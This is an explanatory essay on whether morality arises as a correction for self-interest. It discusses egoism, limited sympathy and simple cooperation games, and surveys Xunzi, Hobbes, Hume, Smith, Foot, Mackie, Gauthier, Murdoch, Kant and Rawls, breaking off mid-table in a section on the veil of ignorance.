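# Does morality arise as a correction for self-interest?

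## What does it mean to say that morality corrects for self-interest?

Morality consists of the standards by which people judge how they and others ought to behave. Many philosophers, and more recently some biologists, have treated it mainly as a remedy for self-interest. They hold that people care most about themselves and those close to them and tend to judge disputes in their own favour, and that moral rules and impartial reasoning developed to offset this. This family of views can be called the corrective account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* quotes the philosopher W. Schroeder, who wrote in 2000 that much English-language moral theory starts from the assumption that ethics exists to combat "the inherent egoism or selfishness of individuals". Critics of the corrective account think that morality owes more to affection, cooperation or plain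 moral insight, or that much of it has little to do with selfishness.

### Wanting more and believing one deserves more

Suppose Ana and Ben restore an old boat and sell it for 1,000 euros. Ana put in most of the hours, while Ben paid for the materials and found the buyer. They never agreed on a split, and Ana now has to propose one, knowing which share will be hers.

Ana may simply want the money. Ben wants it too, and both could state their aim as "I want the larger share", but each would mean their own share. This is an observer-centred goal, a goal defined by reference to whoever holds it, so its content changes from person to person. But Ana may also want only a fair split and still conclude that she deserves more, because it seems obvious to her that hours are what count, just as it seems obvious to Ben that the boat would still be rotting without his money. In that case she has an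 observer-biased belief, a belief about facts or fairness that is distorted in favour of the person who holds it. Both terms come from Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a study of how to design the goals of AI systems.

Real negotiators behave much like Ana. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had pairs of people bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides, and found that each side's idea of a fair outcome favoured that side. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, used a computer laboratory to repeat a well-known 1995 experiment on settling a lawsuit. In the original, bargainers who knew which side they were on reached deadlock more often, apparently because they interpreted the same case materials in their own favour. The repeat produced largely similar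 results.

The two faults need different remedies. If Ana's trouble is her goal, better evidence about Ben's contribution will not move her, since she already knows what is fair and wants something else. A rule she has agreed to might move her, or the prospect of Ben's anger, or more concern for Ben. If her trouble is her belief, a threat will seem unjust to her because she thinks she is already being fair. She needs a neutral judge, or a procedure that makes her settle the principle before she learns which side she is on. Such remedies have some chance of working, since *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews evidence that self-serving judgements of fairness cause deadlock and that this deadlock can be reduced.

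One could tell the two Anas apart by offering a prize for correctly guessing what a disinterested stranger would award her. The greedy but clear-sighted Ana would win the prize, while the biased Ana would guess too high.

### Origin, function, content, justification

The claim that morality corrects for self-interest can mean at least four things. It can mean that morality arose because selfishness was causing trouble, that its function is to restrain selfishness, that most moral rules restrain selfishness, or that morality deserves obedience because it restrains selfishness. These are claims about morality's origin, function, content and justification, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

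Perhaps quarrels over meat in small foraging bands produced the first moral norms. That would not show that morality still restrains selfishness in a country with police, courts and insurance companies, where the law may do most of the restraining. Conversely, moral judgement could restrain selfishness today even if it did not arise for that purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes a view on which moral judgement is a by-product of general intelligence. On this view, people began to judge conduct because they were able to reflect, and pressure to curb selfishness need not have played any part.

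The content of a moral code is separate from both its effects and the origins of moral judgement. A code might consist almost entirely of prohibitions on selfish acts and restrain nobody, because nobody obeys it. Another might consist mostly of rules about food, dress and prayer and restrain selfishness rather well, if people who keep the same demanding observances come to trust and help one another. The history of the capacity for moral judgement also does not determine the judgements people make with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a comparison with physics, which people do with evolved brains although the content of their theories does not seem to come from their evolutionary past. It also allows that the capacity could be a by-product while evolved emotions, such as a preference for kin, shape many moral judgements.

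Justification differs most from origin, function and content. The same entry separates an empirical sense of "morality", meaning a set of human judgements, feelings and habits that scientists can explain, from a normative sense, meaning how people ought to live. Origin, function and content belong to the empirical sense. A person could accept the corrective account of all three and still hold that cruelty is wrong because of what it does to the victim, whether or not the prohibition is useful. Someone else could believe that God handed morality down complete, and yet think that the best reason to obey it is that it keeps the peace. Adams (2012) notes that the most prominent evolutionary histories of ethics aim either to vindicate it or to debunk it, which suggests that the history alone does not settle whether ethics is justified.

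### How selfish are people supposed to be?

Psychological egoism is the bleakest description of the self-interest that morality might correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines it as the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. An ultimate aim is something wanted for its own sake. Someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best one is on Main Street will want to go there, but only as a means. An egoist can therefore admit that people help each other all the time. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. The egoist would say that she ultimately wanted some benefit to herself, whether or not she knew it.

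Egoists sometimes respond to harder cases, such as a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others, by saying that he did what he most wanted and so pursued his own interest. This reply makes egoism true by definition and useless. A soldier who pushes a comrade onto the grenade to save himself is also doing what he most wants, so the theory has to count the two men as equally selfish.

The corrective account does not require egoism. If people were strict egoists, morality could do little more than use praise, punishment and reputation to make good behaviour serve their interests. It could never give anyone a final aim other than their own welfare. Most defenders of the account, including David Hume and J. L. Mackie, start from limited sympathy, a real concern for others that weakens quickly outside family, friends and group. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar view,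 predominant egoism, on which people act unselfishly only rarely, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when friends, family or favourite causes benefit. His view allows for exceptions such as the heroic soldier.

Morality restrains some motives other than self-interest. In the eighteenth century, Bishop Joseph Butler pointed to revenge. The desire that an enemy should suffer aims at neither the enemy's good nor one's own, and people ruin themselves over it. A rule against vengeance therefore corrects something, but it is not evidence that morality is mainly about selfishness.

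A correction for self-interest would usually move people towards impartiality, which in its moral sense means giving no extra weight to a person's interests because of who that person is in relation to the judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) begins from a broader analysis by the philosopher Bernard Gert. A person is impartial in a certain respect, towards a certain group, if it makes no difference to her actions in that respect which members of the group gain or lose. Calling someone impartial therefore requires specifying in what respect and towards whom. A professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee may look after the five equally, put them ahead of other people's children, and judge the job candidates on merit alone. Ana might likewise be impartial among strangers while favouring herself over all of them, so Gert's test detects self-interest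 only if the group includes the judge.

Impartial conduct is not always right, either. A father who promises an heirloom to one of his two sons and then tosses a coin to decide who gets it has been impartial but has broken his promise. Most people also think that parents should put their own children first. Brad Hooker responds by distinguishing three levels at which impartiality can enter: in applying rules, in deciding directly what to do, and in assessing the rules themselves. A rule that requires parents to favour their own children demands partial conduct, but it may still pass an impartial assessment because it lets every parent do the same. A defender of the corrective account can therefore consistently accept family loyalty, though the more partiality morality requires, the less it looks like a correction for partiality.

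### Selfish genes and unselfish people

Even if kindness evolved because it helped genes to spread, it does not follow that kind people have selfish motives. That inference confuses two kinds of explanation. An ultimate explanation gives the reason why natural selection favoured a trait, while a proximate explanation gives the motives or mechanisms that produce the behaviour now. (An ultimate explanation is unrelated to an ultimate desire.) When a mother gets up at night to feed her baby, the ultimate explanation is that her ancestors who did the same left more surviving descendants. The proximate explanation is that she heard the baby cry and wants it to be well. Both explanations are true, and the first does not make her love selfish.

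Richard Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene" has probably made the confusion worse. The phrase is a metaphor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains and Dawkins fully admits. Genes do not try to do anything, and one can tell a "selfish gene" story about any trait that natural selection produces, including devotion. Dawkins did go further in a passage that ProSocial World's *why is everyone still so muddled about selfish genes* reproduces. He expected gene selfishness "usually" to produce selfish individuals, with limited altruism in special circumstances, but that is a prediction about frequency that observation could overturn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, any trait with a genetic basis, including a disposition to care about others for their own sake, can evolve if it has the right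 feedback on the genes behind it.

Biologists add to the confusion by using "altruism" for any behaviour that lowers an organism's reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the motive. Sterile worker ants are altruists in this sense, presumably without intending anything. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson give the opposite example of parents who want their child to flourish for its own sake. These parents are altruists in the ordinary sense, but biologists would not normally call their care altruistic, because it gives the parents more descendants.

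It is harder to say whether a desire with a selfish history can be altruistic. Perhaps small children help only because helping earns them smiles, and later come to want other people's good for itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism says the later desire is still a desire for other people's good, wherever it came from. Its entry on altruism reports a 2019 proposal by Piccinini and Schulz, who also count such a desire as altruistic but put it in a separate "non-classical" class because the person acquired it through rewards to herself. The disagreement seems to be mostly about labels, since neither side concludes that the grown child still helps only to earn smiles.

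### The helping game

A small game makes limited sympathy precise. One person can help another, and if she does, she loses 1 and the other person gains 3. Let the concern weight, w, be how much she counts the other's gain relative to an equal gain of her own, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). Helping is then worth 3w − 1 to her, so she helps unprompted only if w is greater than one third.

She can help without valuing the other person's gain as much as her own. If w is 0.4, the other person's gain of 3 counts for 1.2, which is more than the 1 she would give up, so she helps. If w is 0.2, it counts for only 0.6, and she keeps her 1. When two people can each help the other and both have a weight of 0.2, neither helps and both end with nothing, although mutual help would have left each of them 2 better off. On the corrective account, morality has to make up the missing 0.4, whether through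 guilt, blame or a damaged reputation, or else raise w.

Limited sympathy means that w depends on who needs the help. It might be 0.9 for a daughter, 0.5 for a friend and 0.1 for a stranger, in which case the daughter and the friend get help but the stranger does not. In a strict egoist's ultimate aims, w is 0 for everyone else.

A biased belief can also lead someone to refuse. Suppose the person with a weight of 0.4 persuades herself that her help is worth only 2 to the other person. She then values helping at 0.8, which is less than the 1 she would give up, so she declines. Her refusal looks the same as that of the person with a weight of 0.2, but correcting her estimate is enough to change her mind, while the person with a weight of 0.2 could have every fact right and still refuse.

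Hamilton's rule in biology, named after William Hamilton, is an inequality of the same form. In its simplest form, it states that natural selection favours a gene for helping if b > c/r, where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the recipient and r their degree of relatedness. With the numbers from the helping game, r must exceed one third, so full siblings (½) qualify but first cousins (⅛) do not. Relatedness differs from the concern weight w because it depends on ancestry, and Hamilton's rule counts costs and benefits in offspring. A woman may give an unrelated adopted son a concern weight close to 1. However, a weight between 0 and 1 cannot represent spite, or a person who helps a stranger from duty without caring much about him.

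### What would count as evidence

If the corrective account is right, moral pressure should be strongest where 3w is less than 1, and slight where affection already leads people to help. Much of it does seem to fall where the account predicts, in rules against theft, fraud and broken promises. But people also condemn a mother who starves her child more fiercely than a passer-by who ignores a beggar, even though a mother's concern is normally about as strong as any human concern. A defender can reply that people are condemning the rare mother whose concern has failed. That may be correct, but it shows how easily a defender can make the account fit an awkward case, so it would help to specify in advance what would count as evidence against each version.

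| Claim | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Early norms appeared where low concern for others was wrecking cooperation | Moral judgement came as a by-product of intelligence, or grew out of affection with little conflict to settle |
| Function | People treat each other worse when nobody holds them to moral rules | Behaviour hardly changes, or moral talk mostly serves the interests of whoever is talking |
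| Content | Most rules in most codes restrain people from gaining at others' expense | Codes give much of their space to worship, diet, purity or private conduct |
| Justification | An argument that moral demands lose their authority where they restrain no selfishness | Duties that keep their authority even there |

The content test should also require that the interest a rule restrains conflicts with somebody else's. Otherwise, almost any rule could count in favour of the corrective account, since a fast restrains appetite and a dress code restrains vanity. The account is a claim about what morality is chiefly for, so a single counterexample doesn't refute it. What matters is the proportion of moral rules that fit, which may well differ from one part of morality to another. *On the Functions of Morality*, a dissertation from Duke University, calls the habit of overlooking such complexity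 in the study of human evolution the "monolith fallacy".

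## How have philosophers described morality as a remedy for conflict?

In the third century BCE, the Confucian philosopher Xunzi compared people to crooked wood, which must be steamed and bent before it lies straight. He argued in *The Nature of Man is Evil* that people likewise need teachers, laws and rules of conduct before they behave well. Without these, they chase gain, envy one another and fall into strife. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, the Chinese word translated as "evil" is closer to "detestable", and "nature" covers only the faculties and desires that people have from birth. Hunger is one of these desires and is not wicked in itself. The trouble starts when people follow such desires without reflecting on them. Buckingham's *Xunzi on Crafting Ourselves* quotes a translation in which Xunzi calls people's goodness "a matter of deliberate effort".

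Xunzi credited the remedy to ancient kings, who saw that people with boundless desires would fight over limited goods and so established rituals and ranks. A hungry man who has learned the rules of courtesy is still hungry, but he lets his father eat first. Rituals also shape feelings that have little to do with greed. The three years of mourning for a parent give form to grief that might otherwise overwhelm the mourner. Xunzi thought the kings' rituals succeed because they follow distinctions that people make by nature, such as that between old and young, and he denied that just any convenient set of rules would work.

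Xunzi's evidence is largely a thought experiment. He wrote that without the prince, the laws and the punishments, the strong would at once rob the weak. He may be right, but this supports a claim about morality's function better than one about human nature, since order might collapse even if only a minority were unkind. Xunzi also has to explain how anybody became good. Li, in *Xunzi on the Origin of Goodness*, calls this a seeming mystery, because Xunzi recognised no divine source of goodness and the first sages presumably had the same bad nature as everyone else. Perhaps the sages were intelligent before they were kind. Xunzi compared them to people who mark the dangerous spots in a river crossing, which takes observation more than virtue. But then human nature already included the intelligence to see the problem, which brings Xunzi closer to his opponent Mencius, who called human nature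 good.

### The danger of going first

Thomas Hobbes thought that insecurity could drive even people who want very little to fight. Two farmers with no government over them may each be content with his own field, but neither can be sure that the other is content. Since even a weak man can kill a strong one who is asleep, each has a reason to strike first. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes also listed competition and glory as causes of quarrel.

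The farmers cannot solve this by exchanging promises, because whoever keeps his promise first puts himself at the other's mercy. Hobbes's remedy is a covenant, an agreement in which one party has to trust another to perform later. Everyone covenants to obey a sovereign, a ruler or assembly with the power to punish, so that breaking an agreement usually leaves a person worse off than keeping it. The farmers care no more about each other than before, but it is now safe enough for each to keep his word.

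Hobbes listed moral rules, among them that people should seek peace and keep their covenants. He held that these rules bind people to act only when they can follow them without making themselves prey to others. The sovereign makes it safe to follow the rules, rather than replacing them. However, the covenant that creates the sovereign seems to need the trust that only a sovereign can provide.

### Generosity as a source of conflict

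David Hume avoided this difficulty by starting from a convention, which is weaker than a promise. Two men can row a boat together without having promised each other anything, because each sees that his own stroke is useful only if the other rows too. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the *Treatise* published in 1740, Hume argued that people came to respect property in the same way. I leave your goods alone provided that you leave mine alone, we both see the advantage, and repeated experience of the alternative makes us confident that the arrangement will last. Hume thought that promises also depend on conventions, so the arrangement could not have begun with a promise.

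The convention corrects more than selfishness, which Hume believed philosophers had wildly exaggerated. He wrote that few people love any single person more than themselves, but that in nearly everyone the kind affections, taken together, outweigh the selfish ones. The head of a family usually spends most of his money on his wife and children. Yet this generosity is nearly as dangerous to a large society as the narrowest selfishness, because it extends to too few people. Suppose a father has a concern weight of 0.9 for his daughter and 0.1 for a stranger, and the stranger has a sack of grain that would be worth 1 to either of them. If the father can take the grain and give it to his daughter, he counts a gain of 0.9 against a loss of 0.1, so he steals it even though he keeps none for himself.

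Limited generosity causes this much trouble only because of the kinds of goods people want. Hume distinguished three. Nobody can take another person's peace of mind, and someone who destroys another person's health cannot use it himself. Possessions, though, can pass from one person to another undamaged, and there are never enough of them. Hume thought that if either scarcity or the limits on generosity disappeared, rules of justice would have no use.

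Hume did not regard all of morality as a correction for self-interest. He argued that before there are any conventions, people's moral ideas follow their affections. They blame a man who cares only for his family, but they also blame one who puts a stranger ahead of his family, so their moral judgements reinforce the bias that causes the conflict. Hume thought the remedy had to come from "the judgment and understanding". Once people see that they will acquire more in a peaceful society than in a lawless one, the desire for gain restrains itself. He added that this argument holds whether self-interest is a virtue or a vice.

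Hume argues that the restraint on self-interest has to be a general rule, even though the rule will sometimes give bad results. An honest man who returns a fortune to a miser has acted justly, although the public would have been better off if he had kept it. Hume claims that everyone gains from the scheme as a whole, which would not survive if people broke the rule whenever a particular case seemed to call for it.

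Hume thought that people in a small group can see what they stand to lose when someone breaks the rules, but that people in a nation often lose sight of their own long-term interest in maintaining order. They still notice when somebody else is unjust, and through sympathy they share the victim's distress, so they call injustice a vice rather than just a mistake and extend the judgement to their own conduct. Parents, politicians and the desire for a good name then strengthen this feeling. Hume thought this sympathy was too weak to control the passions but strong enough to make people blame one another.

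### How much pressure does it take?

The helping game shows how strong the blame would have to be. Two people with concern weights of 0.2 refuse to help each other, because each counts the other's gain as 0.6 and the cost is 1. If refusing brought a sanction, or a pang of guilt, worth more than the 0.4 difference, both would help. Each would then end with 2 instead of nothing, and neither would suffer the sanction.

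Hume's rowers may not need a remedy. Suppose two people keep meeting, and each stops helping once the other has refused. Allowing for her concern for the other, a person who refuses gains 0.4 today but loses 2.4 at every later meeting: the 2 she would have received, plus 0.4 because she cares about the 2 the other would have received. She does better to help as long as the chance of another meeting is always above one in seven. This works for neighbours and business partners, but does little for travellers who will never see each other again.

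An outside sanction works only if somebody notices the refusal. If witnesses catch three refusals out of four, the expected value of a 0.5 penalty is only 0.375, and both people go back to refusing. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 4. Sanctions also cost money, and two people who gain 4 between them would lose by hiring a constable for 5. Guilt has the advantage that the person who feels it always knows about the refusal.

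### Correcting people from the inside

Police cannot supply all of the pressure to behave well, since somebody has to make the police behave. In the twentieth century, several philosophers looked for the remedy in people's dispositions. Warnock (1971), in *The Object of Morality*, started from what he called the human predicament, in which people have limited resources, information, intelligence, rationality and sympathies. A farmer who knows that his dam will burst next spring and still puts off the repairs shows weak rationality rather than limited sympathy.

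Warnock thought that morality eases the predicament mainly by counteracting the limits of sympathy. *The Object of Morality, and the Obligation to Keep a Promise* (2020) lists the four dispositions he considered most important: not harming others, treating them fairly, helping them and not deceiving them. He derived a basic moral principle from each. On this view, the remedy is a settled readiness to act well, and someone who has it does not need to calculate what he would lose by stealing.

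Philippa Foot applied the idea to virtues that have little to do with other people. In "Virtues and Vices" (1978), she wrote that each virtue stands where there is "some temptation to be resisted or deficiency of motivation to be made good". Courage and temperance resist the temptations of fear and the desire for pleasure, which often lead people to act badly. Justice and charity make up for a lack of motivation. A man may walk past a beggar because he does not care enough to stop, without feeling any temptation to be cruel. Foot argued that if people were as attached to the good of others as to their own, they would no more need a virtue of benevolence than they need a virtue of self-love. In the helping game, charity raises the concern weight, while courage lets someone whose weight is already high enough act on it when she is frightened.

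Some people are brave or kind without effort, so it seems odd to say that their virtue corrects anything. Foot replied that virtues are corrective for human beings in general. Courage is a virtue because most people find danger hard to face, and the rare person who faces it calmly can have that virtue too. This is a sensible answer, but her theory only partly supports the view that morality corrects self-interest. A man who drinks away his savings, for example, needs temperance to look after his own interests.

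In *Ethics* (1977), J. L. Mackie drew on Hume and Warnock but denied that there are any objective moral values to support the remedy. Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, quotes him as saying that morality "is not to be discovered but to be made", and adds that Mackie thought parts of it might need remaking. Mackie believed that keeping promises was worth preserving but that patriotism might have "outlived its usefulness". Brandon, in *The Anthropocentricity of Ethical Norms as an Argument for Subjectivism*, compares this kind of invention to language. Nobody deliberately invented English, but it persists because it meets certain needs, and those needs limit what it can be like.

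Mackie illustrates this need with two soldiers who hold neighbouring posts against an enemy. They each have a fairly good chance of surviving if both stay, and a much worse chance if both run. But each is safer running, whatever the other does, so two soldiers who think only of their own safety will both run. They would be better off if somebody chained them to their posts, and a tradition of military honour can have the same effect.

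Mackie made this claim only about what he called morality in the narrow sense. As Brandon describes it, this consists of limits on conflict and violence, arrangements such as promising that let people cooperate, and practices for teaching both. Most people's morality includes much more, some of which can conflict with this narrow core. Mackie therefore never claimed that most of what moral codes contain restrains selfishness.

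### People with nothing to offer

David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest alone. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he imagined people who take no interest in each other's welfare (concern weights of 0) and asked what limits on their own conduct they would rationally accept. He thought the problem that morality remedies is ordinary self-interested reasoning, which leaves both players of the helping game with nothing.

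People who agree to cooperate still have to divide the gains, and Gauthier proposed a rule for this. Each party starts from what she could have had without the other and works out the most she could gain from cooperating. Any settlement gives her less than that maximum, so she concedes some fraction of her possible gain. He argued that rational bargainers choose the settlement that makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible.

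Suppose that in the time Ana and Ben spent making the 1,000 euros from their boat, Ana could have earned 200 on her own and Ben nothing, and that benefits are proportional to money. Cooperation then produces an extra 800 euros. Gauthier's rule gives Ana 600 and Ben 400, so each concedes half of the possible gain. Ana cannot improve her starting point at Ben's expense, so her 200 would not count if she would have made it with tools stolen from him. The rule is attractive because neither of them needs to judge how much the other deserves. But the bargain is hypothetical, and it isn't obvious why people should be bound by terms they would have accepted but never did.

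A worse problem with basing morality on mutual advantage is that it leaves out anyone who has nothing to offer. Two selfish neighbours have a reason to penalise refusals to help each other, but they gain nothing by penalising refusals to help a man so severely disabled from birth that he will never be able to return a favour. Gauthier accepted this consequence, and wrote that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality tied to mutual benefit. Hume had imagined rational creatures too weak to resist human beings or to make them feel the effects of the creatures' resentment. He concluded that the laws of humanity would require people to treat such creatures gently, but that justice, strictly speaking, would not.

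Healthy people might become disabled and would want help if they did, which gives them a reason to join an insurance scheme but not to admit someone who was already disabled when it began. Warnock's version handles this case better because he wanted morality to improve the human predicament, which the disabled man shares whether or not he can help anyone in return. But Warnock then cannot promise the strong and selfish that they will benefit from helping him.

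Mackie was fond of John Locke's remark, which Brandon also discusses, that outlaws and thieves keep faith with one another because their gang could not otherwise hold together. Mackie took this to show that rules of justice can work among people who regard them merely as convenient. But the outlaws also rob everyone outside the gang, and their convention gives them no reason to stop.

### Why keep the rules in secret?

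People who do benefit from the rules may still wonder why they should obey them when nobody is looking. In the conclusion of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume described a "sensible knave" who accepts that society could not survive without respect for property, and that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but takes advantage of the exceptions. If he quietly keeps money that a dying friend gave him to pass on, he is richer, and the system of justice that everyone needs survives his cheating.

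Hume conceded that anyone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will be hard to satisfy. Honest people, he wrote, feel a disgust at treachery that no profit could outweigh, and they value their peace of mind. They also often see knaves grow careless and lose their reputations. Even a knave who is never caught has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws". This explains well enough why an honest person would not want to become a knave, but it gives much less reason to be honest to a man who feels no guilt and has no such opinion of himself to lose.

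Hobbes had already answered a similar character, whom he called the Foole, by arguing that breaking agreements is too risky. Someone who breaks his agreements can stay in society only if others mistakenly go on trusting him, and he cannot count on that. The argument is persuasive about betraying allies in a war, but weak about wrongs that are unlikely to be discovered, such as pocketing a banknote in an empty street.

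Gauthier assessed dispositions rather than single actions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most on each occasion. A constrained maximiser helps people whom she expects to help her in return, even when she could gain by cheating them, and refuses to help anyone else. Gauthier argued that if people can partly tell which disposition others have, the constrained disposition benefits a person more, because others will cooperate only with those who seem to have it.

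Whether constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones depends on how well people read each other. Suppose that half the population has each disposition and that nobody cares about anybody else. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other four times out of five and help each other, gaining 2 each. The fifth time, both refuse. When a straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one, the straightforward maximiser passes for honest one time in five, gaining 3 while the victim loses 1. In all other meetings, nobody gains or loses anything. Constrained maximisers then average 0.7 per meeting and straightforward maximisers 0.3. If recognition falls to three meetings in five and deception rises to two in five, straightforward maximisers do better, averaging 0.6 to the constrained maximisers' 0.4.

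The reply fails against Hume's knave because others do not see through him. A liar this gifted has no selfish reason to reform, even if, as Gauthier could say, such people are rare. It is also doubtful that a reason to acquire a disposition is always a reason to act on it. A man may be safer if his enemies believe that he will take revenge at any cost, but taking revenge may still be foolish once they have attacked. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) says that the part of Gauthier's programme received with the most scepticism is his claim that rational agents would choose to constrain themselves, and objects that he never specified how they would do it. In a 2013 essay, Gauthier stopped trying to derive cooperation from maximising and instead treated cooperation as part of rationality.

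Foot also changed her mind about whether moral judgements necessarily supply reasons for action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) notes. In the early 1970s she allowed that a person with no moral concerns might have no reason to be just, but in *Natural Goodness* (2001) she treated indifference to justice as a defect in practical reasoning. On her later view, the knave does have a reason to be honest, though the reason is not that honesty will benefit him.

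The knave mainly undermines the claim that morality is in every individual's interest. He is less of a problem for the claim that morality restrains conflict, because honest people can tolerate a fair number of knaves. If they help everyone they meet and a tenth of those people never help in return, they still average 1.7 per meeting, compared with 0 in a society where nobody helps. They would remain better off until knaves made up two thirds of the population.

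## How have philosophers tried to correct a biased point of view?

Hobbes and Gauthier tried to make fair dealing serve each person's interests, but they left each person judging disputes from his own side. Other philosophers thought this one-sidedness was itself the fault. Ana decided that hours should count for more than money when she was the one who had put in the hours. These philosophers wanted her to judge from a different point of view, but they disagreed about which one, and about whether she would be making a mistake if she refused to adopt it.

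### Correcting for distance

Hume needed a correction of this kind because he traced moral approval to sympathy, which fades with distance. In the third book of his *Treatise*, he raised the objection to his own theory that moral judgements would then vary with the judge's position far more than they do. People feel more for their countrymen than for foreigners, but they approve of the same good qualities in China as in England. A man may be fonder of his hard-working servant than of Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from Roman history, without thinking the servant has the finer character.

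Hume thought that people correct their feelings as they correct their eyesight. Someone walking away looks smaller, but nobody says that he is shrinking. In the same way, people judging someone's character set aside their own position and consider how he affects his family, friends and others who deal with him. Hume called this taking up a general point of view. They still rely on sympathy, but with the people around the person they are judging. They can therefore admit that an enemy is brave, even though his courage works against them.

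People have a practical reason to correct a biased point of view. If everyone judged only from his own position, people would constantly contradict one another, and each would contradict himself whenever his position changed. In his later *Enquiry*, Hume added that moral words depend on this correction. A man who calls somebody "my enemy" describes a relation to himself, but when he calls somebody "vicious", he expects his listeners to be able to agree.

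Hume admitted that people's passions often do not follow their corrected judgements. A man who ranks Brutus above his own servant will probably still do more for the servant. The general point of view is also vague about whose reactions matter. A military commander may be kind to his soldiers but ruin the country he invades, and Hume gave no exact rule for who counts as having dealings with the commander.

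In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith applied the comparison with eyesight to a person's view of himself. From his desk, a landscape of woods and mountains took up no more room than the small window he saw it through. To compare their real sizes, he had to imagine standing at an equal distance from both. Smith thought that someone weighing his own interests against a stranger's must likewise look through the eyes of a third person with no particular connection to either of them. He called this person the impartial spectator, and wrote that only by consulting this "judge within" do people see what concerns them in its "proper shape and dimensions".

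Smith's best-known example is a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man expresses his sorrow and returns to his business. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of letting all those people die to save the finger. Smith thought that the man's benevolence was too weak to explain this horror, and that he holds back because he is aware of how he would look to a spectator who saw him as one person in a crowd, no better than the rest.

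People acquire this spectator by living among others. Smith wrote that someone who grew up alone could not judge his own character, just as he could not judge the beauty of his own face without a mirror. Because the spectator depends on other people, it is easy to corrupt. In wartime, a citizen hears the applause of his own side, and the neutral countries that might judge him fairly are far away. People also deceive themselves. While a man is angry, he sees only his grievance, and afterwards he would rather not think badly of himself. Smith's remedy was for people to form general rules while watching others, when their own interests are not at stake, and then hold themselves to those rules. Hume's property rules restrain people who want too much, but Smith's rules are also meant to correct a biased belief, since the angry man sincerely thinks he is right.

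Smith did not think the spectator demands equal concern for everyone. A man in a race for wealth may run as hard as he can, and the spectators will sympathise with his wish to win, but they will turn against him if he trips a rival. Ana could therefore bargain for the larger share with a clear conscience, as long as she did not lie about her hours.

### Looking again

Iris Murdoch argued in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) that stepping back does little good if the ego has already distorted what a person sees. Her example is a woman who thinks that her son has married beneath him. The woman finds her daughter-in-law noisy, unpolished and childish, but always treats her perfectly. She then realizes that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, so she decides to look again. Gradually, the girl comes to seem spontaneous rather than undignified. Murdoch supposes that the young couple have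 emigrated or that the girl is dead, so the mother's moral effort can change only how she sees her daughter-in-law, not how she treats her.

Murdoch called this patient and just way of looking "attention", a term she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil. People can practise it on things that have nothing to do with morality. Murdoch described staring out of a window, brooding over some injury to her pride, and then noticing a hovering kestrel. For a moment she thought only of the kestrel, and when she returned to her grievance, it seemed less important. Learning Russian is another exercise, because the grammar doesn't depend on what the student would like it to be.

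A spectator with no connection to the family might well have agreed that the girl was vulgar, since he would have had no reason to get to know her. Murdoch's remedy requires closer knowledge of one person, rather than the distance from everybody that Smith's requires. But it is hard to tell whether the woman has corrected a bias or acquired a new one, since Murdoch allowed that the woman might have changed her mind partly because she did not want to think of her son as unfortunate. Attention also gives limited help in a dispute like the one over the boat, because Ana might come to see Ben with complete fairness and still not know how to divide 1,000 euros.

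### Making an exception for oneself

Immanuel Kant located the bias in the principles on which people act. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), he wrote that when we break a moral rule, we do not usually want everyone else to break it too. In his account, we want the rule to stand while "making an exception in our own favor", perhaps just this once.

Kant tested a principle by asking whether one could will that everybody act on it. Suppose a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he never will. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and he could not get the loan. Hume's sensible knave fails the test for the same reason, since he profits from other people's honesty while being dishonest himself. But the knave might reply that he never willed any universal law and only wanted the money. The test can persuade him only if he already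 accepts that he should act on principles fit for everyone.

The test works less well against a man who neither harms nor helps anyone. Kant granted that a world of such people could exist, but he argued that nobody could will it, because everyone will sometimes need help. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874; seventh edition 1907), replied that a strong man might weigh his chances and conclude that he would do better if nobody helped anyone. In the helping game, a selfish man who expects four requests for help for every one he makes would lose 4 and gain 3 under a rule of mutual aid, so he can consistently will a world without help.

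### Choosing without knowing one's place

One could ask people what they would choose if they did not know their own position, instead of asking them to ignore it. Kariv and Zame (2008), in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, attribute this idea to the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. On this view, fair-minded people should choose for society as if from behind a veil of ignorance. They may be as selfish as they like behind the veil, because they do not know which choice would favour them.

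In the 1950s, Harsanyi supposed that the chooser has an equal chance of being each person, while Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), supposed that she does not know the odds. The difference matters even when there are only two people, one of whom is better off whatever the chooser picks.

| | Better-off person | Worse-off person | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
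| Option B | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

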